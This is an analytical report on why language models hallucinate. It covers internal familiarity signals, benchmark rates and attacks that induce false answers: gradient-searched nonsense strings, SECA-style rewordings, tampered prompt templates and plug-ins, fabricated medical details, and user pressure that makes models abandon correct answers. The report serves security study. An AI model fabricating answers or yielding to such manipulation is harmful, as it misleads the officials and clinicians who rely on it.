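The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. They often had to change features far beyond their natural strength to get an effect, and turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also chose to present cases where their method had worked.

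### Is declining really the default?

A model can represent a name as unfamiliar without having learned to act on that information. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied twelve models from four families using the names of Polish people and places. The activations distinguished real names from invented ones in every family, yet the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each. Only Gemma-4 refused, in 52% to 64% of answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities.

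When a model already tends to refuse some questions, familiarity strongly affects how often it does so. Gemma-4-12B normally refused 24% of questions about well-known athletes and 73% of those about obscure or invented ones. Adding the familiarity direction reduced refusals for the obscure or invented athletes to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Subtracting the direction raised refusals for the well-known athletes to 100%. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. The experiment covered only one model and 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used in the test.

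Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a process that looks almost like the reverse of Anthropic's. They compare the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer, $c^*$, with that of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention, $a^*$:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x).$$

When $\Delta$ is positive, the model leans towards answering question $x$. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. $\Delta$ was still positive for an average of 27% of questions with no available answer, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The parts of the network that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act mainly in the last fifth, often too weakly to reverse the result.

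These accounts agree that a model can hallucinate while its activations contain evidence that it shouldn't answer, but they are otherwise hard to compare because they concern different models and different kinds of question. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that recalling a fact is partly separate from judging whether one can answer. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the judgement depended most on layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas earlier research had placed factual recall about one-third of the way through.

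When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts of a model that favour answering, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. If the decision were a simple contest between "answer" and "abstain" parts, the removal should have made the model more cautious. The "answer" parts evidently also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is also related to refusing a harmful request. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared pairs of questions that differed in a single element, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel called *Starlight Reverie*. They calculated separate activation directions for missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, steering along any one of these directions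 also affected the other kinds of abstention. A technique that weakens a model's safety refusals might therefore make it invent more answers, but Itai and colleagues changed activations and did not test such techniques.

### The search for hallucination neurons

A more ambitious idea is that a few individual neurons, the basic units of the feed-forward networks, are responsible for hallucination. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, put trivia questions to six models ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$, they measured

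$$\frac{\lVert h_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $h_j$ is what the neuron adds to the activations and $h$ is what its whole feed-forward network adds. They then trained a simple classifier to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible.

Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can be enough to distinguish true answers from false ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, a selected set of about one in every 100,000 neurons did this for trivia answers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the same number of random neurons. But on questions about invented things, the neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random ones.

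Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Greater activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), believe misleading text, abandon a right answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. They could also use these neurons to detect false answers in the base models, which fits the argument that hallucination begins in pretraining.

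Later work supports the detection results better than the idea of special neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two 4-billion-weight models and could again predict false answers. But 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in one model behaved very much like neurons the method had not selected, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

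Cavus and colleagues' attempt to control behaviour had small effects. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, which is odd if these neurons cause errors. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have been unrelated to hallucination. The researchers did not check whether the intervention had damaged the model's general abilities.

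The neurons linked to hallucination also seem to vary by subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six domains, including law, finance and flaws in computer code. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their classifiers scored 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 across domains. A detector built on trivia questions might therefore be of little use for legal questions.

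### Memory against context

Sometimes a model has the right fact and still gives a wrong answer. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes this from ignorance and tests for it by varying the prompt's tone and persona while keeping the question the same. A model can also answer wrongly when facts stored in its weights conflict with text in the context, because its answer may follow either one.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists. In many of the errors, a learned association, such as one between a scientist and an institution or award, overrode the detail in the prompt that determined the answer. The candidates' fame alone did not explain this. In one Claude setting, the error rate was 34.2% when the wrong candidate was less famous than the correct one or equally famous, and 17.4% when the wrong candidate was more famous.

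Context can also override a model's memory when it shouldn't. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a model adopts false claims about Marie Curie because the prompt contains them. Developers can't solve this by making models rely more on their memory, because retrieval-augmented generation only works if a model accepts information it didn't already have. An attacker could exploit either failure, by using a strong association to override the context or by planting a document to override the model's memory.

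### How one error leads to another

Once a model has written a false title, that title is part of the context for everything that follows. The model may then supply a year, co-authors and a summary to match.

The Anthropic researchers traced a similar process in arithmetic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned that the user had got 4. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, a number it had found by dividing 4 by 5. The actual cosine is about 0.755. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model consistently changed its working to reach them. In this experiment the user supplied the answer that the model worked back from, but a model's own earlier mistakes are also part of its context.

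Written reasoning can also make a model more certain. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B work through mathematics problems and asked it at successive points whether it could solve them. As the working grew longer, its estimates moved closer to a definite yes or no. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's final judgment of whether it could solve the problem, not with whether its solution was right, so the result doesn't show that the model became more accurate.

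The signals that would let a model detect an error may weaken over a conversation. *Squish and Release* (2026) reports that accumulated pressure to go along with a false statement suppressed activity in layers 24 to 31 that had responded correctly earlier in the same conversation. Inserting activations from another prompt could reverse the suppression. None of these experiments measured how often one false statement leads to more in ordinary use.

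### Could an attacker create false familiarity?

If familiarity helps determine whether a model answers, a question that makes something unknown seem familiar might lead the model to invent an answer when it would otherwise decline. This is still an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues, Brzezinka and the Anthropic researchers all changed activations directly, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do. No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether raising the familiarity signal with specially written questions reduces refusals.

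The nearest evidence concerns software packages. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found that models were about seven times more likely to fabricate an answer about a correctly spelled fictional package than to fall for a misspelled name. This fits the idea that plausible names register as familiar and misspellings, like "Michael Joordan", do not. But the study examined only the models' answers, and a general tendency to help with code could produce the same pattern. A direct test would measure the familiarity signal for each name, then reset the signal for a fictional name to the level typical of unknown names and check whether the model starts declining again.

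It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the models that governments and companies now use. Most of the neuron and steering experiments used models with 2 to 35 billion weights, and the largest model had 70 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which researchers also studied, dates from 2024. Gao and colleagues found that changing the neurons had less effect on larger models, on average. Similar signals appear in every model family that researchers have examined, so the leading models of 2026 probably have them too, but the signals could have less influence on what those models say.

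Someone who can edit a model's weights can make it refuse less often without writing clever questions. When Ferrando and colleagues altered Gemma 2 2B's weights so that no part of the model could produce the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

Ordinary training can also do damage without an attacker. When Fu and colleagues taught seven models new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B's judgement fell almost to chance. Further training on the judgement itself repaired the damage and kept most of the new knowledge. An agency that trains a model on its own files would therefore need to check both whether the model has learned what the files contain and how well it judges which questions it can answer.

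## How often current models hallucinate

Published tests give an agency some indication of how often a model answers when it shouldn't, but their results look contradictory. On one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 50%. On another, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra answers about 98% of questions correctly. On a third, the best setup researchers tried in early 2026 had a hallucination rate of about 30%, even with web search. The tests use different questions and count errors differently, and none of these figures measures how often a model errs in ordinary use.

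### What the rate counts

The 4% and 50% come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models answer each question once, in their own words and without search or other tools. The company keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

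Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$h = \frac{I}{I+P+N},$$

where $I$ is the number of wrong answers, $P$ the number of partly right ones and $N$ the number of questions the model did not attempt. Right answers don't appear in the formula at all. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, so it can be far higher than the share of all questions that the model got wrong. If $a$ is the share of right answers, the share of wrong ones is

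$$(1-a)\,h.$$

For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all questions.

The table applies this to four models from late 2026. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Some figures are approximate because they were calculated from others that Artificial Analysis publishes. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the test's own page, and those for the other models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

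| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score of the four models but also the highest hallucination rate. It fails to get the right answer on only a few questions, but on more than half of those it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A model's hallucination rate can rise without any additional mistakes if the model learns the answers to questions on which it used to abstain.

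A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because it can decline to answer nearly every question it might get wrong. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by today's standards. On an earlier version of the list, Artificial Analysis ranked an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with a rate of 1%.

The best model for an analyst depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty Kalai and colleagues attach to a confidence target of 50%. For a 90% target the penalty is 9 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Gemini 4 Argon about +29. The two would have equal scores at a penalty of roughly 3 points. These estimates assume that neither model changes its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if its instructions stated a high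 penalty, although the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did not abstain nearly enough.

### The 4.2% figure

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The number is roughly right, but it is a percentage of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. The article also lists the model among those that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so it was wrong on at most about 2.3% of all questions.

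The figure also appears to apply to only one setting of the model. Users can choose how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasons before it answers, and Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for medium effort and 11% for high. It isn't clear why the rate would be higher with more reasoning, but perhaps reasoning for longer makes a model more likely to commit to an answer. Fu and colleagues saw something like this when Qwen2.5-7B worked through mathematics problems, but that is a much smaller model and a different task.

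Rates also depend on the version of the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which dropped public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Net scores fell by only 2 points on average, but a single model's hallucination rate can change much more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model on the old version, compared with 4% on the new one at the same setting. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Correcting faulty questions may have lowered Argon's rate more because a cautious model makes few real errors, so faulty questions could account for many of its apparent ones. Whatever the cause, the drop from 15% to 4% does not show that the model improved, and rates from the summer of 2026 are not comparable with those from November.

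### Changes since 2025

Comparisons within the old version are safer and show rapid progress. In November 2025 Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was right on 63% and had a rate of 51%, so it was wrong on about 19%. Most of that 30-point fall came from right answers, whose share rose by 24 points, while the share of partial answers and abstentions rose by only about 6.

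Google's Gemini 4 Argon improved in a different way. It got 50% of the old questions right, 5 percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, but it was wrong on only about 7.5%. Kalai and colleagues worry that developers won't give up accuracy to reduce hallucination. Argon is a leading model from a large developer that has lower accuracy but hallucinates less, whether or not Google intended the trade.

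The ranking of companies has also changed. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same hallucination rate. Buyers who remember one company's models as hallucinating less may be relying on results for models that are no longer in use.

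Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, looked at a wider range of weaknesses. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend, estimated how much of the original effect remained, and called the finding "expired" if a fifth or less did. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

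Some earlier findings about hallucination are out of date, including those on invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely fabricated citations, though some other models still fabricate them. Hallucination in niche subjects and the invention of software package names have declined but not disappeared.

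This pattern fits the singleton-rate argument, which applies to obscure facts but not to widely listed titles. But training models to abstain could also have reduced invented references.

Courts haven't seen the same improvement. According to Voss, a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. The count could rise even while the error rate falls, because far more people may be using the tools, some with older or cheaper models, and a fabricated citation can take months to be discovered.

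The trend in flattery is mixed. One of the three findings that grew stronger is that a model's praise follows the user's stated preference. But 6 of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception expired, including the tendency to abandon a right answer when the user objects. Models may therefore have become more likely to praise a draft that an official says they like, but less likely to abandon a right answer when the official disputes it.

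### Adding web search

AA-Omniscience tests memory, but many products let a model search the web. The model can then look up a fact instead of remembering it, but it has to find the right page, read it and report its contents correctly.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested how often models hallucinate in multi-turn conversations. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, and required models to cite a source for each factual assertion. An automated judge then searched for the cited sources, fetched the full text where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the text supported the assertion. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

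Many of the remaining errors misreported what a source contained. A model can cite a real judgment but attribute to it something the judges never wrote. Search therefore turns some extrinsic hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which are easier to check, but only if someone opens the source. A reader who sees a working link may be less likely to open it.

Fan and colleagues also say that hallucination gets worse over a conversation, as the context grows and early errors lead to later ones. Tests that ask only one question per conversation can't detect this.

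Claude Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examined why models with search fail to use evidence they have retrieved. With the search results held fixed, it found unfaithful citations in 1.0% of the graded answers from the lightest GPT-5.6 model and 1.8% of those from GLM-5.3-Flash.

The 1.0% and 1.8% rates are far below HalluHard's 30%, but they cover only one type of error, and the prompts were different. Most prompts in *Retrieved but Not Read* required a short answer on a fixed line, which software could check. HalluHard asks for open-ended answers on subjects chosen for their difficulty, and each answer contains many assertions that can be wrong. An official's request for the date of a treaty is closer to the prompts in *Retrieved but Not Read*, while a request for a briefing on the treaty's legal history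 is closer to those in HalluHard.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, tests models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four, with small changes of name, order or layout within each family. Every model attempted every task six times, without tools.

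The researchers used these attempts to estimate how often a model would get an entire family right if it tried each of the four tasks four times.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

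These numbers exaggerate how often models fail at easy things. Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if it had tripped up at least one model on a panel of earlier ones, and kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original task. Nor are most of the failures invented facts. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In another 8% the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one in front of it. (People do this too. Asked about an event that never happened, three of four human participants named a real treaty.)

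Only 4% of the models' wrong answers were noncommittal. Claude models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues did not count expressions of doubt in right answers, so these figures don't show whether a Claude model's doubt is a useful warning.

Automated grading adds some uncertainty to these results. The grader was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and models acting as judges favour their own output, a finding that has grown stronger according to Queen and Zou. The grader had a reference answer to compare with, which leaves less room for favouritism. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the failures, it flagged 3% of the answers graded wrong as possibly right. Small grading errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors.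 *Retrieved but Not Read* warns that a few grading mistakes could substantially shift rates as low as its own, even though people confirmed every unfaithful citation.

None of these tests includes an adversary. Humanity's First Exam did look for questions that make models fail, but only simple and fair ones, and no one planted false pages for the models in HalluHard to find. The repeated trials give some evidence on whether a model's errors are random or fixed, which determines how useful they are to an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra would get about 97.5% of the tasks right on all four tries and about 2.1% wrong on all four. It would get fewer than one task in 200 right on some tries and wrong on others, so almost all its failures are repeatable. For the much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, results could vary between tries on about 31% of tasks.

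Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same tasks. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on four versions of a spatial puzzle, and 15 of them failed the same version. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three versions produced 11 wrong attempts combined. Someone with no access to an agency's model could look for failures like this in a public model, and there is a fair chance that some would also occur in the agency's.

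## Attacks through the question or image put to the model

Researchers have written software that changes the wording of a question, or the pixels of a picture, until the model answers wrongly. This finds failures faster than asking a public model thousands of ordinary questions and noting its mistakes. The method works in the laboratory, but it is harder for a real attacker to use, because the person he wants to deceive usually writes the question.

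### Nonsense strings

Early experiments did not require the question to make sense. Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, collected common-sense questions that a model answered correctly, and made a false answer to each by swapping its subject, verb or object. One such answer was that Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election. They then looked for an input $\tilde x$ that made the false answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible:

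$$\tilde x = \arg\max_x \log p(\tilde y \mid x).$$

The search starts from random tokens. It calculates the gradient, which shows roughly how each possible replacement would change the probability of the false answer. It then tries a random selection of the promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Calculating the gradient requires white-box access.

The resulting strings are meaningless to people, but they made the small model Vicuna-7B produce the chosen falsehood in 80.77% of cases and LLaMA2-7B-chat in 30.77%. When the search started from a real question and could replace only a few tokens, the rates were 92.31% and 53.85%. All four percentages are consistent with a test of just 26 questions, so they are rough. Both models date from 2023.

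Yao and colleagues also proved that changing the input can make an attention block, a basic component of these models, produce any output. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because their proof changes every input token's representation into that of the desired token, and the block merely passes that representation on.

An official is unlikely to type a string of gibberish into a chatbot. An attacker could type the string and circulate a screenshot of the answer, but forging the screenshot would be easier.

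### The search for a natural rewording

Later attacks require the altered question to mean the same as the original. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, state the problem for a model that answers a question $q$ from a document $c$:

$$q^* \in \arg\max_{q' \in \mathcal A(q)} \; \mathbb E_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q', c)}\big[H(q', c, y)\big].$$

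The score $H$ increases as the answer $y$ departs further from the document, and $\mathbb E$ averages the score over the answers the model might give. The set $\mathcal A(q)$ contains only questions equivalent to $q$, meaning that each implies the other. The attacker changes only the question, not the document.

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, had already tackled a multiple-choice version. Their method maximizes the probability that the model picks a particular wrong option, usually the one it already finds most likely. One language model suggests rewordings, the search selects those that make the wrong option most probable, and another language model checks that they keep the original meaning. The search keeps the best three and repeats for up to 30 rounds. For example, a question asking for $p$ in $24 = 2p$ might become one asking which number gives 24 when doubled. The attacker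 doesn't need the target model's weights, but does need its output probabilities (grey-box access in the narrow sense) and the right answer to give to the helper models.

The main test used 347 exam questions that all seven target models originally got right. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that another model judged false or unfaithful to the question. With the original wording, GPT-4o-mini failed at least once in 30 tries on no more than 6% of questions in any subject. With the new wording, it failed at least once on 7% of law questions and up to 46% in other subjects. The rates on a single try, which are more relevant to an official who asks once, ranged from 3% to 34%.

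Comparing success rates for one try and 30 also indicates how consistently the same questions fool a model. In biology, reworded questions fooled GPT-4o-mini 20% of the time on one try, but only 30% fooled it at least once in 30 tries. If every try had an independent 20% chance of working, almost all the questions would have worked at least once. Most of the failures must therefore come from a minority of questions that fool the model repeatedly, and an attacker could identify these in private. Llama-3-3B was less predictable, since reworded questions fooled it 25% of the time on one try and 92% fooled it at least once in 30.

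The search is also cheap. Attacking 100 questions took 8 to 16 hours of computing on graphics processors, or 5 to 10 minutes each.

### Questions about a supplied document

Sharma and colleagues adapted several attacks to questions about a document. With white-box access, they used a gradient search similar to Yao's but allowed only replacements that fit the context and kept the question's meaning close to the original. With grey-box access, they used SECA's search. With black-box access, one language model proposed rewordings while another scored the target's answers for faithfulness to the document.

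They tested five small open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and five models available to them only through an online service. The table shows how often a black-box version of SECA succeeded against the online models, as a share of the questions that each model had answered faithfully in their original wording. FailSafeQA uses long company filings, ANAH-v2 covers general subjects such as events and public figures, and FaithEval uses deliberately false passages.

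| Model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51% | 40% | 57% |

GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22% on FaithEval, which is the source of the study's headline figure, a loss of faithfulness of up to 50%. The share fell by 22 and 24 percentage points on the other two sets.

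The gradient search did much worse, succeeding in at most 27% of cases against any of the small open models. When the researchers loosened its limits on how much a question's meaning could change, it made two of these models fail almost every time, but the final check rejected at least 85% of the new questions because they no longer meant the same thing as the originals.

Neither study included the largest models of its time, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra handled small changes to Kelly and colleagues' simple tasks well, which gives a hint about the models of late 2026, but that test did not include a search for the most harmful change.

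### What the attacks count as success

When a model departs from a false passage, its answer may be true. One FaithEval passage describes the facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. After a rewording, MiniMax-M2.1 correctly called the disease a transmissible cancer, and Sharma and colleagues list this as a successful attack. That is fair for a test of faithfulness to a document, but the lower attack success rates on FailSafeQA and ANAH-v2 are more relevant to an agency worried about false answers.

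Some of the other successful attacks made the model refuse to answer. Several of the white-box and grey-box attacks steered it towards the phrase "Unable to answer", although the document contained the answer. Sharma and colleagues sorted the successful attacks by type of failure, allowing more than one label for each. For the grey-box version of SECA, 56% involved abstention and 6% involved unsupported or fabricated content. The black-box attacks did not aim for that phrase, and about 23% of their successes involved abstention, 11% to 20% fabrication and 29% to 36% faulty reasoning. Fabrication is therefore a small part of the total, though faulty reasoning can also give the reader a false statement.

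A false refusal can still be useful to an attacker, because an official who reads that a file contains no answer may stop looking. In NIST's terms, causing a false refusal is closer to making a system unavailable than to corrupting its output.

Omissions may be harder to notice. In another example, GPT-5-nano correctly listed five subsidiaries of a bank holding company. When the question was reworded, it listed only three, all of them real. A reader who had not seen the filing could not tell from the shorter answer that the list was incomplete.

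SECA has the opposite problem with abstention, because its prompt requires the model to start its answer with the letter of an option, which prevents it from declining or reasoning first. The results therefore show how often a rewording leads to a wrong choice when the model has to choose, not how often it makes the model invent something when it could have said "I don't know".

The new questions also may not all mean the same as the old ones. When two people reviewed the decisions of SECA's checker, one rejected 23% of the rewordings it had accepted and the other rejected 32%. In an example from the 2026 study, about an earthquake in South Korea, the original question asked for the cause that experts first suspected, and the new one asked for the leading theory. These are different questions because, according to the passage, the experts changed their minds.

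Another weakness of the black-box results is that the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored answers during the search and counted the successes at the end. Two people largely agreed with its judgments on a sample of 150 cases, but a search for answers that the model counts as successes will also find some that it counts by mistake.

### Who controls the wording

Sharma and colleagues present their attack mainly as a way to find the worst case. People phrase the same question in many ways, and some may choose a harmful wording by accident. This is a reliability problem, but it becomes a security problem when someone other than the victim writes part of the prompt.

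An insider or supplier could word a shared prompt template to cause errors. An office might, for example, circulate a standard question in which staff fill in a company's name, and a reviewer would see nothing unusual in it. Automated pipelines offer a better opportunity, because a program may ask the model the same question about every new document without anyone reading it. An attacker could also tamper with the software between the user and the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that compromised plug-ins and other third-party components can alter the input without the user's knowledge.

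Someone with this much control could just add an instruction to answer falsely. Liang, Peng and colleagues exclude such prompts from their definition of an attack, which is reasonable because a model that obeys them is following instructions. An attacker could still use them, and would have reason to prefer a subtle rewording mainly if somebody was going to inspect the template.

Both studies also searched for a new wording for each question, so they don't show that one template could spoil the answers to many questions the attacker hasn't seen.

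### A false detail in an honest question

An attacker doesn't need to control the prompt if the victim already believes something false and includes it in the question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis* by writing 300 patient cases, each containing one fabricated test, sign or condition. Examples include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. The researchers gave the cases to six models under three conditions, producing 5,400 answers, and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

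The rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and conditions. Reducing the randomness of the output made no significant difference. A one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

A newer model did worse without the warning and better with it. In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, and that a one-sentence warning reduced this to 7.67%. But every case in these experiments contained a fabrication, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. Before adding such a warning to all its prompts, an agency would need to know how often the warning makes the model doubt real but obscure details.

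The 65% is far higher than the rate OpenAI published for the same family of models. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*, the company found that GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.6% of challenging healthcare conversations when it reasoned before answering. The two tests differ in many ways and may have used different versions of GPT-5, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the effect of the false detail. It does illustrate that a low average rate is a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates when someone has tampered with the question.

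One explanation for these errors is that developers train models to be helpful. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested five models with simple questions about drug safety. The oncologist Danielle Bitterman says in the group's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness before critical thinking. Familiar-sounding names may also contribute, because "serum neurostatin" sounds like a real test, but none of these experiments examined the models' internal workings.

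Mahmud Omar, the lead author, says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that false details mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental", though nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive a doctor. An attacker could exploit this by forging a report that mentions a nonexistent weapon or agreement. An official who reads the report and asks a chatbot about the weapon may get a fluent description of it and take that as independent confirmation. The attacker doesn't need access to the chatbot, or to know which one the official uses.

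The official might also paste the forged text into the prompt. In a similar test, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus is told to drink cold milk. Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically* reports that models failed to challenge about 9% of false claims in casual language, but about 46% of those in clinical language. A forger who can imitate an official style would therefore have a considerable advantage.

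Sources differ on the study's size. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine models and more than a million prompts, while Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives 20 models and over 3 million.

Some of the resulting errors are more dangerous than others. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They point out that a hallucination rate gives an invented citation the same weight as an invented treatment protocol, although acting on one would lead a clinician to do something very different from acting on the other.

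### A user who insists

A model that answers correctly at first may switch to a wrong answer when the user disagrees. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes a test called EchoBench in which a confident user asks a model to confirm a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 45.98% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59.15%. Some models built for medicine exceeded 95%, though partly because they failed to follow instructions at all. Claiming to be a senior physician was the most effective form of pressure.

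Both of the general-purpose models date from early 2025, and Queen and Zou's retests suggest that this weakness has largely faded since then.

These rates also don't show whether repeating a false claim five times works better than stating it once. Fan and colleagues and *Squish and Release* both give evidence that long conversations are riskier, but this doesn't settle the question. The first study involved no hostile user, and the second is more about activity inside a model than about the answers users see.

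An outsider usually can't join an official's conversation with a chatbot, but he may be able to influence it by first convincing the official of something false. The official then sincerely argues for the false claim, and may mention his rank or experience. If the chatbot agrees with him, he may lose his last chance to discover the mistake.

### Altered images

An outsider can attack more directly through images, because people often ask models about images that somebody else made. A vision-language model converts an image into a series of internal representations and processes them along with the text. An attacker can change the pixels slightly so that the image looks the same to a person but the model describes it differently.

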